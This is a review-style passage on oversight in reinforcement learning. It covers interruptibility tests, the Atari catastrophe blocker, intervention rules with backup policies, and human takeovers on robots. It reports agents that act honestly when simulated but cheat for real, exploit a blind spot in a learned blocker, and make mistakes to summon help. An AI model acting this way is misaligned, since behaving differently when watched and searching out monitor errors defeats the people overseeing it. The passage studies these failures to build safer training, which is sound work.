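Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward. No algorithm behaved well in both the off-switch world and the whisky world, because each either takes changes to its actions into account or doesn't. The designer can get good behavior in both by choosing which actions to record. With executed actions recorded in the off-switch world, Q-learning ignores the interruptions, and with intended actions recorded in the whisky world, it learns to avoid the damage.

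A third test shows why it can be useful for a learning algorithm to ignore oversight. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in both it could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent cheated. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning cheated in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. It earned much less, but its failures revealed the flaw in the reward.

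### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

The work on interruptions assumes that a person is available to interrupt the agent. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much human supervision this requires in deep reinforcement learning. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for about 4.5 hours. When the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

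They chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. To avoid missing any, they set the blocker's threshold low, so that it blocks an action even when there is only weak evidence of danger. A low threshold also blocks some safe actions, so it can be raised gradually until the agent can learn the game.

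In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

For comparison, the researchers penalised some agents for catastrophes without blocking them, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot the danger. After an agent had avoided the zone for a while, further training overwrote what it had learned. Even an agent that had mastered the game behind the blocker still tried to enter the zone about once in 80 episodes. It stopped trying only when the researchers both removed the randomness from its policy and froze the network so that it stopped learning.

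Blocking did not appear to slow learning, and the blocked agents improved faster than the penalised ones. But the comparison overstates the advantage of blocking, because the penalties were enormous and some penalised agents in Road Runner got stuck with policies that made them die quickly.

#### Where the blocker failed

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. An early blocker prevented the usual form of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker didn't detect the danger. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

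The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, 50 times lower than the 0.005 without oversight, but the aim was zero. The failure illustrates a general weakness of learned filters. If an agent gets more reward when the filter errs, it will in effect search for those errors.

#### The cost of human attention

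Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

time = (seconds per frame) × (frames per catastrophic attempt) × (catastrophic attempts needed to train the blocker).

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was low because an untrained agent often heads for the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, that figure rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, nearly a year of eight-hour shifts, to teach the blocker one simple rule. An agent that rarely attempts forbidden actions therefore takes longer to supervise than one that often does, because the blocker needs examples of what to block.

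Montezuma's Revenge is a game with many ledges to fall from, and agents of the time took around 100 million frames to find them all. Training one would have required at least a year of human oversight. The researchers concluded that their method would not scale and suggested using agents that learn from less data or seek out catastrophes early.

These estimates are for 2017 algorithms. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) added demonstrations so that the agent didn't have to start from nothing. The robots described below learn real tasks within hours, which makes it practical for a person to watch all of their training.

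### Ending the episode at an intervention

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) replaces the person with a backup policy and an estimate of risk. The method doesn't need an exact safe set, and its goal is a final policy that can run without help.

Let Q(s, a) here be the estimated probability of eventual failure if the agent takes action a and the backup then takes over, with later failures counting for less. The method intervenes when

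Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup's action) > η,

that is, when the proposed action adds more than η to the risk. If η is 0.05 and the backup's own risk is 2%, the rule blocks an action with a risk of 10%. If the backup would probably fail anyway, with a risk of 90%, the rule permits an action with a risk of 92%. A rule that blocked every action above a fixed risk would keep handing control to a backup that was no longer any use.

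After an intervention, the backup brings the machine to safety, but the learning algorithm receives no data from this phase. Its record ends with the proposed action, a reward of −1 and no further rewards, so the agent can't gain reward from a good backup. Phan and colleagues' penalised pendulum training, described earlier, worked in much the same way.

#### The guarantee

Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has size R. Let P be the discounted probability that the best safe policy would trigger an intervention, and let the trained policy be within ε of the best return in the modified task. Then, without the backup:

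- loss of return ≤ (R + 1/(1 − γ)) · P + ε
- probability of failure ≤ (probability of failure with the backup on) + ε/R

The first bound limits how much performance the agent loses by being cautious. If the best policy never triggers the rule, P is zero and only the training error remains. The second bound shows that the agent can do without the backup, because a policy that still relied on interventions would collect penalties and score badly in the modified task.

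Wagener and colleagues use R = 1, so the second bound gives a strong guarantee only if the training error is very small. At γ = 0.99 the return can reach 100, and a training error of 0.1, or 0.1 per cent of that maximum, allows 10 percentage points of extra failures. Raising R to 100 would reduce this to 0.1 points and only about double the factor in front of P, but the larger penalty could make the task harder to learn.

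The rule must also allow at least one available action whenever it blocks another. Otherwise, the agent can get more reward by entering a state where every action is blocked. For example, a route that earns 5 before an unavoidable intervention is still worth 4 after a penalty of 1, so the agent will prefer it to a safe route worth 3.

#### Results

The experiments used PPO. A simulated point robot earned rewards for circling fast along a path partly outside its permitted region. Its backup was to brake. The method had fewer violations in training than three constrained-learning methods, and it was safer and earned higher returns than they did in deployment.

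In the second task, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The researchers tried a simple rule that predicted the height after one step, and a planner that looked several steps ahead. The simple rule prevented all violations during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. Policies trained with the planner were safe. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule often acted when no permitted action was left, which breaks the condition above.

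### Human takeovers on real robots

In robot learning, people now take over mainly to get the robot unstuck, steering it through the difficult part. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the system that most later studies use as a baseline. The operator watches a robot arm and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse. The robot earns a reward only when it completes the task.

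The off-policy algorithm keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for the robot's own experience. Corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its records from each buffer, so human actions make up a much larger share of the training data than of the robot's operating time.

The robots reached a 100% success rate on every task, including assembling a car dashboard and inserting a memory card. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the share of time under human control fell to zero. The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, in which the policy simply imitates the operator's corrections. With about as much human help, it succeeded in 49.7% of trials and took almost twice as long per attempt. Removing the human input shows how much it mattered:

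| Task | No human input | 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The full method normally starts with only 20 to 30 demonstrations, so takeovers helped far more than extra demonstrations on the first two tasks. The two helped equally on flipping, because it is too fast for useful corrections.

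Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the critic overestimate values and can make training unstable. The overestimation probably occurs because the critic learns to rate early states highly even though success from those states still depends on the operator.

### When people step in, and how well they correct

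Saunders and colleagues' blocker assumes that a person reacts to a bad action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this by recording eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Takeovers differed in that the robot had made little progress, or had gone backwards, over the preceding steps.

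The corrections were also worse than demonstrations and often followed a different approach from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side, which makes imitating them risky. In one experiment in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), HG-DAgger's success rate dropped to 40% as poor corrections accumulated, while a method that adjusts the balance between imitation and reward reached a stable 100% after an hour. *ROVE* (2026) also treats corrections as mixed in quality when working with humanoids, which are hard to steer by remote control.

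These findings make it hard to decide what the critic should learn from a takeover. An older method, RLIF, gives a negative reward when a takeover begins. But if people react to several unproductive steps, the last one may not be the cause. *ReF-HIL* (2026) therefore corrects up to ten of the robot's own steps before each takeover. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that if a person rescued the robot halfway through a successful episode, the steps that made the rescue necessary shouldn't get full credit for the success.

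Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give a bonus for the person's actions, to draw the robot towards situations that people consider promising. With a single critic this can backfire. A bonus of 0.5 on the first step of a takeover can raise the value of the mistake just before it by almost as much, so the robot learns to make mistakes that summon help. Their method trains two critics:

- task critic: target = r + γ · (task critic's value of the next step)
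- optimistic critic: target = r + bonus + γ · (task critic's value of the next step)

The policy follows the optimistic critic, but only the task critic's values propagate to earlier steps, so the bonus does not spread beyond the takeover. In simulation, success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. The new method had the highest success and needed fewer interventions, while HIL-SERL and RLIF didn't learn the tasks in the time allowed. When a real two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the new method succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the best alternative never did. The samples are small, and only one person supervised the training on the real single-arm tasks, so the ranking could change with other operators.

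Luo and colleagues note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstated how good the policy was, because operators kept rescuing it. The *ReF-HIL* experiments avoid this by testing each final policy on its own.

### Training a model to take over

Several recent systems again use a trained blocker, but the model now also steers the agent. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot is exploring unproductively and bring it back to a more promising state. On real manipulation tasks, it reduced human interventions by 57% compared with leading methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) instead trains a model of the environment to predict how likely a person is to take over, and the policy uses that prediction as a warning of risk.

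A model trained once on human decisions can become outdated as the policy changes, which happened to the Road Runner blocker. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the intervening model keeps learning alongside the policy. It decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand control back, while a person stays ready to stop the robot if both the model and the policy fail.
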